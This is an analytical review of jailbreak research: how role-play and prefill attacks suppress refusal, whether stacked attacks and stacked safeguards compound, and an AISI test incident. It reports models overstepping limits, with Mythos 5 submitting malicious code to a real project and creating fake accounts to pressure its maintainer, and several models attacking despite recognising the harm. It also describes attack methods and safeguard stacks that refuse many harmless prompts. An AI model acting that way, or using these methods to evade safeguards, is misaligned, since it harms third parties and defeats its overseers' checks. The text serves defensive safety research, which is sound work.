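To test whether activity at the answer start affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues first edited that activity to add back the harm signal that the role play had removed. On AdvBench, their best settings restored refusal to 100% in Llama under all four prompts, and to between 71% and 100% in Gemma and Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the edit raised refusal by nearly 100 points under two of the prompts but by only 0.2 points under the military prompt.

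They also removed the signal from plain harmful requests. In the three smaller models, this stopped refusals up to 96.8% of the time, depending on the model and prompt group, but it lowered Qwen3's refusal on AdvBench by only 6.4 points.

These are the best results from many settings, and the researchers tested each edit on the same requests they had used to create it. In a stricter test, they chose the settings on one set of requests and applied them unchanged to 258 others, though 230 of those had appeared earlier in the project. They measured how the scenario or the closing instructions changed the model's average activity at the start of the answer, then reversed that change without altering the prompt.

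Without a persona, reversing the scenario's effect lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and reversing the effect of the instructions lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. With a persona, the results were less consistent. Reversing the scenario's effect still lowered Gemma's harmful compliance by 68.1 points but made almost no difference in Qwen3.

The edits show that activity at the start of the answer helps determine whether a model refuses, but not that the role play works by blocking the harm signal. A strong enough push towards refusal should make a model refuse anything, as Arditi and colleagues found with harmless instructions. An edit that reconnected the harm signal to the answer should restore refusal mainly for harmful requests.

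Reversing the scenario's effect reduced compliance with harmful requests, but it also made the models refuse more benign requests in the same role-play prompts. Benign refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama, 87.4 in Gemma, 13.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.3 in Qwen3, though Qwen3 also had the smallest reduction in harmful compliance.

The edit's effect on usefulness is harder to judge. Under the military prompt, only 9.3% of Gemma's answers to benign requests were useful before the edit, and most were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After one version of the edit, Gemma refused every benign request, but 43.4% of its answers also included useful help. A safeguard that refused so many legitimate requests would still be hard to deploy.

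The researchers then looked for smaller parts of Llama that carried the scenario's influence. They took three attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text, and replaced their output with the output recorded when the scenario was absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. Doing the same to random groups of heads did not reproduce the drop.

Those heads can't be the whole mechanism, because the reverse replacement raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. It is also unclear whether they respond to the difference between instructions to carry out an activity and instructions to analyse it, as they seemed to, because swapping their output between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance.

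These experiments suggest that a persona attack can succeed while much of the harm signal remains at the request. None of them included information about the user, so they provide no evidence that a protective cue strengthens that signal.

### An attack that begins after the prompt

Another attack, the *prefill attack*, leaves the prompt unchanged. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, as if the model had already agreed to comply, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 3%. In a larger model with 14 billion parameters, it fell from 100% to 15%.

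Kwon trained a probe to recognise harm from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, its average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered under attack and 0.055 for benign ones. The attack could not have changed these scores, because its words come after the point the probe reads. A strong harm signal was present from the start but did not prevent compliance.

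With a weaker prefill, however, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm signal partly predicted which. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the probe scored the refused one as more harmful 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Length and alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. Harm therefore still counted against compliance when the attack was moderate, as it would if harm and attack pressure were competing on a hidden scale.

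Kwon also tried to restore refusal during the answer. Adding the harm direction over the first half of the answer raised refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Refusal was only 6% when the direction was added over the second half. Adding a random vector of the same strength over the whole answer gave 14%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

In a more drastic edit, replacing the activity at the start of the answer restored refusal to 100%, whether the new activity came from harmful or benign prompts. Restored refusal therefore isn't enough to show that the harm signal caused it, which is a reason for caution about the 100% refusal rates in the role-play study too. A control using random pushes would show how much of the recovery in that study came from the harm signal.

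The prefill attack seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given, which is one side of the conflict that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. It may not act on safety training in particular. In a model without safety training, Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefilled words. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while an equally large disruption elsewhere left them at 64%.

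### What happened when the purpose changed

A small part of Kwon's study tested stated context with 24 dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. One small model refused between 33% and 71% of them, depending on the context. Without any context it refused 62%, and the prefill attack reduced that to 0%.

These percentages correspond to 8, 17 and 15 of the 24 requests, so the lowest and highest rates differ by nine requests. Kwon describes the result as exploratory. It suggests that stated context can affect refusal in a model whose internal signals researchers can read, but the experiment needs repeating on more requests and larger models.

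Kwon did not combine the attack with different contexts, so the result can't show whether context still mattered under attack. A test that combined them should use the weaker prefill to avoid the floor effect seen with DeepSeek's jailbreak.

Such a test could also distinguish an attack that outweighs a warning from one that weakens its link to behaviour. As a simple illustration, let h be the harm signal from the request, u the extra warning from a protective cue, and a the pressure from the attack:

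log-odds of refusal = g · (h + u) − a

The factor g measures how strongly the warning affects the answer, and equals 1 without an attack. If the attack only adds pressure, g stays at 1 and the cue keeps its full effect in log-odds, as the additive view predicts. If the attack also reduces g to 0.2, a cue that shifts the log-odds by u = 1 without an attack shifts them by only 0.2 under attack. The interaction contrast is then (g − 1) · u = −0.8, even though the cue is still intact inside the model.

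The role-play study's scores compare average patterns of activity, not the effect of a warning on refusal, so they don't estimate g. To estimate g, researchers would have to vary the cue and the attack together, and measure both refusal and the harm signal in the same runs.

### Recognising harm only when asked

A gap between judgement and behaviour can also appear without a jailbreak. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

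In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Nobody had written a prompt to make the model do this. The pressure seems to have come from the task, because attacking the project looked like a way to complete the challenge.

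The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so AISI tested whether it would stop if given better information. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They resumed the task from the model's own summary of its earlier work, which they edited to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate runs, they asked the model whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was within scope.

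After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers to questions described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But the model continued attacking in every observed run, even with 16 edits.

Six of the seven models compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behavior was clear in just three models, so its size depends on the question.

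This is weaker evidence about internal signals than the role-play experiment. An answer to a separate question shows that the model can recognise the harm, but it doesn't show that the harm signal was active during the attack. The models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In the rest, they may never have considered it.

When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often reasoned badly. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. If they are right, the pressure of the task distorted the models' judgement as well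 as keeping them from acting on it.

In 100 other simulated challenges, run to see how common the behaviour was, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Part of this improvement may come from the newer model recognising the tests, since Anthropic's later models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated that its tool results were fabricated.

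A ceiling effect may also have hidden a small benefit from the edits. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack had a much clearer effect, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That instruction always appeared with the 16 edits, so the experiment can't show whether knowing that the maintainer was real made the instruction more effective.

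## Do stacked attacks reinforce one another?

Many jailbreaks combine several techniques in one prompt. In the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, a scenario and closing instructions raised harmful compliance much more together than separately. But the researchers had designed those parts to fit together, so we can't infer from this result what happens when an attacker combines techniques that were developed separately. Whether we conclude that techniques reinforce one another also depends on how well we expect the combination to work.

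### Three meanings of "synergy"

Two attacks have *synergy* when they work better together than expected. Researchers calculate the expected success rate in at least three ways. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of the two attacks alone, and p₀ the rate with no attack.

The weakest definition requires only that the pair beat the better of its two parts. The second requires it to beat the rate expected if the parts succeed independently:

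p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

This formula comes from research on poisons. As *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) recounts, Bliss introduced it in 1939 to study toxins in insects. If two poisons act independently, an insect survives only if it survives both. The third definition requires the pair to beat the sum of the two effects in log-odds:

log-odds(p₁) + log-odds(p₂) − log-odds(p₀)

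Suppose that one attack succeeds 20% of the time, another 30%, and the pair 40%, while 1% of requests succeed with no attack.

| Definition of synergy | Rate the pair must beat | Does 40% count? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the better part | 30% | Yes |
| Better than independent successes | 44% | No |
| Better than the sum in log-odds | 91% | No |

If the two attacks' successes were unrelated, an attacker who sent each request twice, once with each attack, would succeed at least once on 44% of requests. Combining the attacks in one prompt, with a 40% success rate, would then be worse than trying them separately. But if the weaker attack works only on requests that the stronger one also breaks, trying both would succeed on just 30%, and the combined prompt would be breaking some requests that neither attack could break alone. Researchers need results for individual requests to tell these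 cases apart.

Independence may also be the wrong expectation for jailbreaks. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains that Bliss's model suits poisons that cause the same outcome by different routes, perhaps by damaging different vital systems. But two jailbreaks that both suppress refusal act by the same route.

The log-odds test depends heavily on how often the model complies without an attack. If that rate were 15% instead of 1%, the pair would need to exceed only 38%, so 40% would count as synergy. Some researchers use percentage points instead. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies coding prompts, not jailbreaks, adds the separate effects to the starting rate. In the example with a 1% starting rate, the expected rate would then be 49%.

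Drug researchers have the same problem. According to *Drug Combinations*, two standard definitions of synergy can give very different results, depending on how S-shaped the response curve is.

### Testing every pair

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of paired attacks in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. They took 12 simple techniques, including translation, paraphrasing, role play and fictional framing, and had a language model rewrite harmful requests with each one. They combined two techniques by applying the second to the output of the first. Order can matter, so they tested all 132 ordered pairs on the 520 AdvBench requests.

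The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose models that would block direct requests but not every weak attack, so the results provide little evidence about newer models with stronger safeguards.

Most techniques rarely succeeded alone. The average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Fictional framing succeeded between 46.6% and 69.9% of the time, and excluding it lowers the averages to 9.8%, 7.3% and 3.4%, respectively.

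Bugnot and colleagues then judged each pair by two measures. *Completeness* counts the requests for which both changes are still recognisable in the final prompt, because the second rewrite can erase the first and leave only one technique to test. *Validity* is whether the pair succeeds more often than either technique alone. An attack succeeded only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the original request.

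Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests. The researchers attribute the failures to interference, cancellation and incompatibility, but they don't report what share each accounts for.

The low share comes partly from how they filtered the pairs. For each model, they dropped every pair whose completeness was below the median, which removes about half of the pairs whatever the data. Their conclusion that roughly half of all pairs fail to preserve both changes follows from this rule. Of the remaining pairs, about 10% to 28% beat both of their parts.

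That is still low, because if adding a second technique made no difference, chance would put about half of the remaining pairs above the better of their two techniques. Most pairs therefore seem to have done worse than the better technique alone. One group of pairs combined prompt injection, which tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions, with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing. Both changes usually remained intact, but the pairs succeeded only 0.76% of the time on average, compared with about 5% for the better technique in each pair alone.

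However, Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only from requests where both changes survived, but used all 520 requests for the single techniques. If the changes survive more often on requests that are easier or harder to jailbreak, a pair can look more or less effective than it is. Recalculating the single-technique rates on the same requests as each pair would fix this.

Validity is also the weakest of the three definitions of synergy. On DeepSeek, the two best techniques after fictional framing succeeded 16.3% and 14.4% of the time. A pair made from them would count as valid if it succeeded 17% of the time, even though at least one of the two would succeed 28% of the time if their successes were independent. At most 5% to 14% of pairs therefore have synergy by the second definition, and the share may well be lower.

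### Do the gains carry over between models?

No pair of techniques worked better than both of its techniques used alone in all three models. According to the text, pairs that included fictional framing beat only the weaker technique and did worse than fictional framing alone, though one table seems to show otherwise.

The result counts against strong transfer between models, because if gains carried over reliably, most pairs on the shortest of the three lists would also appear on the other two. Probably no pair would appear on all three if the lists were unrelated. Some pairs did help on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with so few successful pairs, a weaker tendency to carry over would be hard to detect.

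Some of the failures also come from how the techniques were combined. A rewriter may be unable to work with an obfuscated request, and most pairs that began with obfuscation had a completeness of zero. An attacker could avoid this problem by putting the techniques in separate parts of a prompt. Bugnot and colleagues accept that attackers might do better if they choose the order, use more than two techniques or adjust to the model's replies, and describe their results as a lower bound on the threat.

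### When people choose their own combinations

Human attackers choose combinations they expect to work, which makes their attacks more realistic but the effect of combining techniques harder to measure.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, October 2025) reports on a challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva 7B, a small Italian and English model. They had two hours to attempt tasks such as getting the model to give dangerous information or reveal a secret word. The researchers labelled the techniques used in each of the 1,364 conversations, and the attacks succeeded in 185 of them.

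The most effective pair of techniques fails even the weakest test of synergy, because adding the second technique made no visible difference to the success rate. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. Combined attacks that included one of its two techniques succeeded in about 19 of 61 conversations, or 31.1%. Leaving out the 20 conversations that also used the other technique gives 13 of 41, or 32%. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) nevertheless cites this pair among its evidence that "attackers win by recombining components."

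A single technique could do as well as the best pair. Gradual escalation succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations (33%) where students used it alone. The best pair appeared in only 20 conversations, so the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to rank it reliably against either comparison.

The pair also stands out because the researchers picked the best result from many combinations. Suppose students had used each of 20 pairs in 20 conversations, and every pair had a true success rate of 15%, close to the overall rate in the challenge. There would still be about a 75% chance that at least one pair succeeded six or more times.

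Students' choice of task can also skew the comparison between combinations. One task, which asked students to get around an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%. If every attack succeeded 48% of the time on this task and 10% of the time on the others, regardless of technique, a pair of techniques that students used on this task in half of its conversations would succeed 29% of the time, compared with 10% for a pair they never used on it. When Giarrusso and colleagues left this task out, a different combination ranked first.

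Combinations can also look less effective than they are because students choose when to use them. A student may add a second technique only after the first has failed, so combinations would appear more often in difficult conversations. Better students might also prefer certain combinations, which would make those combinations look more effective than they are. Assigning techniques to students at random would remove these biases.

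Collections of successful jailbreaks have a similar problem. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and at British and American government institutes. Some use one mechanism and others stack several. Collections like this show that skilled people use stacked attacks, but they don't show how many similar stacks failed or whether the successful ones needed every part.

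### Repeated attempts with an added prefix

One older combination of attacks clearly helped. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent a harmful request repeatedly, with small random changes each time, until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. They then added a second jailbreak, a fixed prefix, before each request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the prefix was a many-shot attack with 100 examples, and for the other models it was one that another language model had refined.

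The table shows the share of 159 HarmBench requests that succeeded within 6,000 attempts. The last column gives the number of attempts the combined attack needed to match the result without a prefix.

| Model | Repeated attempts | With prefix | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
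| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

The prefix raised the success rate on all four models, and an attacker needed far fewer attempts. Cost would fall less than the number of attempts, at least on Claude, because 100 examples make every prompt much longer.

On Claude, the combination also seems to pass the second test of synergy. The many-shot prefix alone succeeded 6.3% of the time. If the two attacks succeeded independently, combining them would work 75.8% of the time, well below the observed 89.2%. But the 6.3% apparently comes from one attempt per request, while the combined attack had up to 6,000 attempts per request.

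Repetition alone can make a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests when asked once, but roughly 7% of them within 500 identical attempts. To test for synergy on Claude, the researchers would have needed to send the prefix with each unaltered request 6,000 times as well. We know that adding the prefix helped, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the two attacks reinforced each other.

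### Composite attacks on 2026 models

The largest recent test of stacked attacks is by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Each attack had a core strategy that carried the harmful request, and could add elements such as a persona, a change of encoding or a scripted follow-up message. They allowed only one change of encoding or medium per attack, because models often can't read a prompt after several. Bugnot and colleagues found the same incompatibility between some of their rewrites.

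These rules allow more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced *red-teamer*, a person who attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. The table shows the results from June and July 2026.

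| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert may have known which techniques reinforce each other. But the expert also left out techniques that rarely work, which would raise the success rate even if every technique had the same effect in every combination.

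The 75% cutoff can also exaggerate the difference, because an attack that improves from 70% to 76% goes from not counting to counting as universal. The expert's attacks also tended to work best on the same models and domains as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the same weaknesses and did not find new ones.

Adding more techniques to an attack doesn't always make it stronger. For each technique, the team compared random combinations that included it with those that did not. Some techniques raised the success rate, while others made almost no difference or lowered it. The effects of some techniques also varied between models and domains.

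These averages can't show whether two techniques reinforce each other. The random set could help, because the team chose the additional elements independently. The team could estimate how two elements interact by comparing attacks that contain both, only one, or neither, although rare pairs might appear in too few attacks for a precise estimate. They did not report this comparison.

The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. When checked against human judgements, the automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would appear to work on only about 76% of them, barely above the cutoff.

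None of the 1,500 combinations reached the 75% cutoff for a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though some could still have succeeded on fewer requests. Finding none among the 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would meet the cutoff as the team measured it.

The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can work better against the most robust models but cost much more to run. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by random search, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues think the stronger results come from more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

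## Do stacked safeguards protect more than one alone?

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, add a safety prompt, and have separate classifiers check the user's message and the model's answer. An attack then has to get past every layer. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the next misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, 1% of attacks get past both.

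That calculation assumes that the layers fail on different inputs. If the second layer misses the same attacks as the first, it adds no protection, and 10% of attacks still succeed.

### What correlated failure costs

Suppose two layers check the same inputs and fail at rates p₁ and p₂. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and rises towards 1 as they fail together. The share of attacks that both layers miss is:

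joint failure = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%, then 6% get past both when their failures are independent. A correlation of 0.5 between their failures adds 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9.2 percentage points, which brings the joint failure rate to about 15%. This is about two and a half times the independent rate, but still lower than the 20% that the stronger layer misses alone.

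With these failure rates, r can't exceed about 0.76, because the weaker layer must fail on some inputs that the stronger one catches. At that limit, both layers fail on 20% of inputs, the same as the stronger layer alone, so the weaker layer adds nothing. Even then, adding a second layer does no harm as long as it only blocks inputs and doesn't change what the model or the other layer receives.

### Layers that work in different ways

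Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often five safeguard layers fail together on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Four layers were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed more, 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Pairing a judge with the rules therefore worked better than pairing it with the other judge.

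Yang also converts joint failure into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint failure) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual failure rates. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge count as about 2.1.

These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human reviewer. The rules look even more useful if referrals count as misses. Across the four possible stacks of three judges, adding the rules then caught a total of 86 harmful actions that the stacks had missed, while adding a fourth judge caught 22. With referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21.

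However, an independent layer can still be inaccurate. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% in a third that covered mostly cloud computing. The experiment also included no actions adapted to evade the rules, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

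Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots. The errors of a probe that reads a model's internal activity and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than a group of classifiers that used more compute, when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

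### When the attacker adapts to each layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks that adapt to the safeguard they face. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
- two probes, which read the target's internal activity at different depths
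- a filter for text that a language model finds improbable
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a system prompt that primes the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and follows the majority

The researchers used an automated attack to search for a way past each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, and repeated the process three times. They first checked whether the same requests succeeded against different safeguards, which is called *shared vulnerability*. It does not require the safeguards to fail on the same prompt, because the attacker can write a new one for each safeguard.

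Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards on Vicuna arose because some requests are easier to get past the model than others. The correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ran from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the correlation for any pair of safeguards from that level. Adjusting for how easily each request gets past Vicuna removed 71% of the average correlation.

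Differences in difficulty between requests can make safeguards fail together even when they share no flaw. Suppose two unrelated safeguards each miss 40% of attacks on an easy half of requests and none on a hard half. Each misses 20% overall, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 4%. But 16% of attacks on the easy half get past both, which is 8% of all attacks. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

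To study whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while the improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none. The failures of the filter and that probe therefore had a correlation of 1 with each other and with those of the undefended model. A designer who saw only the correlation between the two safeguards might mistake their lack of effect for a shared weakness.

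### The assembled stack

The researchers also attacked complete stacks. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna.

| Stack on Vicuna 7B | Attack success | Best safeguard alone | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 65% | 47% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack outperformed its best member by about seven points, a much smaller gain than predicted from the separate tests.

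The prediction in the table is the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard when the researchers tested each one alone. It overestimated the protection from the six-layer stack and from all four pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that safeguards interact in ways that testing them separately can't reveal.

The randomness of the attack could explain much of this gap without any interaction. The prediction counts a request only if a separate search succeeds against each safeguard, whereas the stack faces only one search. Two searches that each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. A stack of two safeguards that did nothing would therefore fail on 74% of requests, seven points more than predicted. The real pairs fell short of their predictions by seven to nine points.

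Multiplying the success rates would be far more misleading. Six safeguards that did nothing would appear to cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 16%, because the calculation counts the model's own resistance once for each safeguard. It makes more sense to compound the proportional reductions. By that method, the six real safeguards should have left a success rate of about 64%, not far from the 57% measured.

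The false refusals are better evidence of interaction. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused under at least one of them. The seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. The result was the same in all three repetitions and didn't depend on an attack search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model answers and can affect each other.

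The full stack's false refusals make it hard to justify. The guard model alone let 3% of attacks succeed and refused 26% of harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards lowered attack success by one percentage point, which could be chance, and raised false refusals by 57 percentage points. Without the guard model, the stack refused 82% of harmless prompts and still let 57% of attacks succeed.

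On Llama 2, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attack attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Even with no safeguard added, Llama 2 refused half of the prompts in one harmless set and 88% in the other.

### Why the guard model may not be enough

The guard model looks like the only safeguard worth keeping under the first attack, but not under the second attack Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, in which a language model rewrites the request. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first's search budget, so it succeeded less often overall.

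| Safeguard on Vicuna 7B | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The guard model stopped almost all of the first attack's attempts but made little difference against the second. About 81% of the second attack's attempts failed with the guard model in place, compared with 78% with no safeguard. The priming prompt had no measurable effect on the first attack but cut the second's success rate by about two thirds.

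This reversal is a good reason to layer safeguards. An attacker who could choose between the two attacks would succeed 19% of the time against the guard model alone and 75% of the time against the priming prompt alone. If each safeguard worked as well in combination as it does alone, the attacker would succeed at most 7% of the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test that pair, and an attack aimed at both safeguards might do better. The pair would also lead to many more refusals of harmless prompts, since the priming prompt alone raised them from 8% to 39%.

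### Combinations that worked

Luo and Han (2026) are more optimistic in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, picked five effective attacks to represent the main types, and dropped the defence combinations that most harmed ordinary answers. They tested the remaining defences on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5.

The table gives the attack success that remained, as a percentage of its level without a defence. The last column is the product of the figures for the separate safeguards.

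| Safeguards | Best one alone | Combined | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard, checking prompts | 29.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, checking prompts | 20.1 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, checking answers | 29.2 | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, checking answers | 29.2 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard on prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 29.2 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

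Every combination protected much better than its best member alone, but less well than it would have if the safeguards failed independently. The estimates for independent failure are rough because they come from multiplying averages over five attacks and two models. Still, the shortfall fits what Yang found with judges. GuardReasoner alone cut the attack success rate by about two thirds, but adding it to two similar models lowered the rate only from 16.3% to 13.3%.

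Luo and Han recommend three stacks of safeguards, which they tested again on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of harmful requests. The stacks reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. However, the models also refused 1.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts with the stacks in place, compared with none without them. These prompts were deliberately borderline, so the refusal rate should be lower in ordinary use.

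### Do fixed attacks explain the disagreement?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether stacking works. A likely explanation is that Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. The number of turns can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used single-turn attacks.

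Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards can be much less effective against attacks adapted to them. Their improbable-text filter blocked all 100 prompts from a fixed attack but none of the 100 from a search that took the filter into account. One of the probes blocked 89% of plain harmful requests and none of the adapted ones. The aggregator cut the fixed attack's success rate from 32% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 74% to 65%. With only fixed attacks, most of these safeguards would have looked worth stacking.

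The choice of safeguards matters too. Luo and Han's recommended stacks rely mainly on guard models, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, which included a guard model, held the first attack to a 2% success rate. Used alone, most of their other safeguards did almost nothing against that attack, so they had little protection to add. Across the studies, a stack works when the individual safeguards in it are effective, and testing safeguards separately tends to overstate the benefit of combining them.

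The second attack made one guard model nearly useless, and it might also defeat similar models. Neither study tested a stack of several guard models against an attack adapted to all of them, so it is unknown whether a stack would withstand one. That test would be the most informative next experiment.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight defences together on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. On average, 12 of the 16 attacks succeeded 5% of the time or less, but the other four still succeeded 17% to 34% of the time. None of those four builds on an existing jailbreak prompt, so the defences may all have depended partly on recognising familiar attacks.

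The layers around the strongest models are harder to measure. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks almost never succeeded against leading proprietary models, which left almost no failures to compare. Developers could test the layers by switching them on and off. But OpenAI left some safeguards out of its published jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6, so those results can't show how much protection the layers add to one another.

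### Safety prompts and self-reminders

A *self-reminder* is a safety prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly, usually placed around the user's message. It needs no extra model, so any company can add one at almost no cost.

On average, self-reminders give little protection. Chu and colleagues found that they lowered attack success by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the attack. In Luo and Han's tests, a self-reminder removed 18.1% of attack success, compared with 54% to 80% for the guard models in their recommended stacks.

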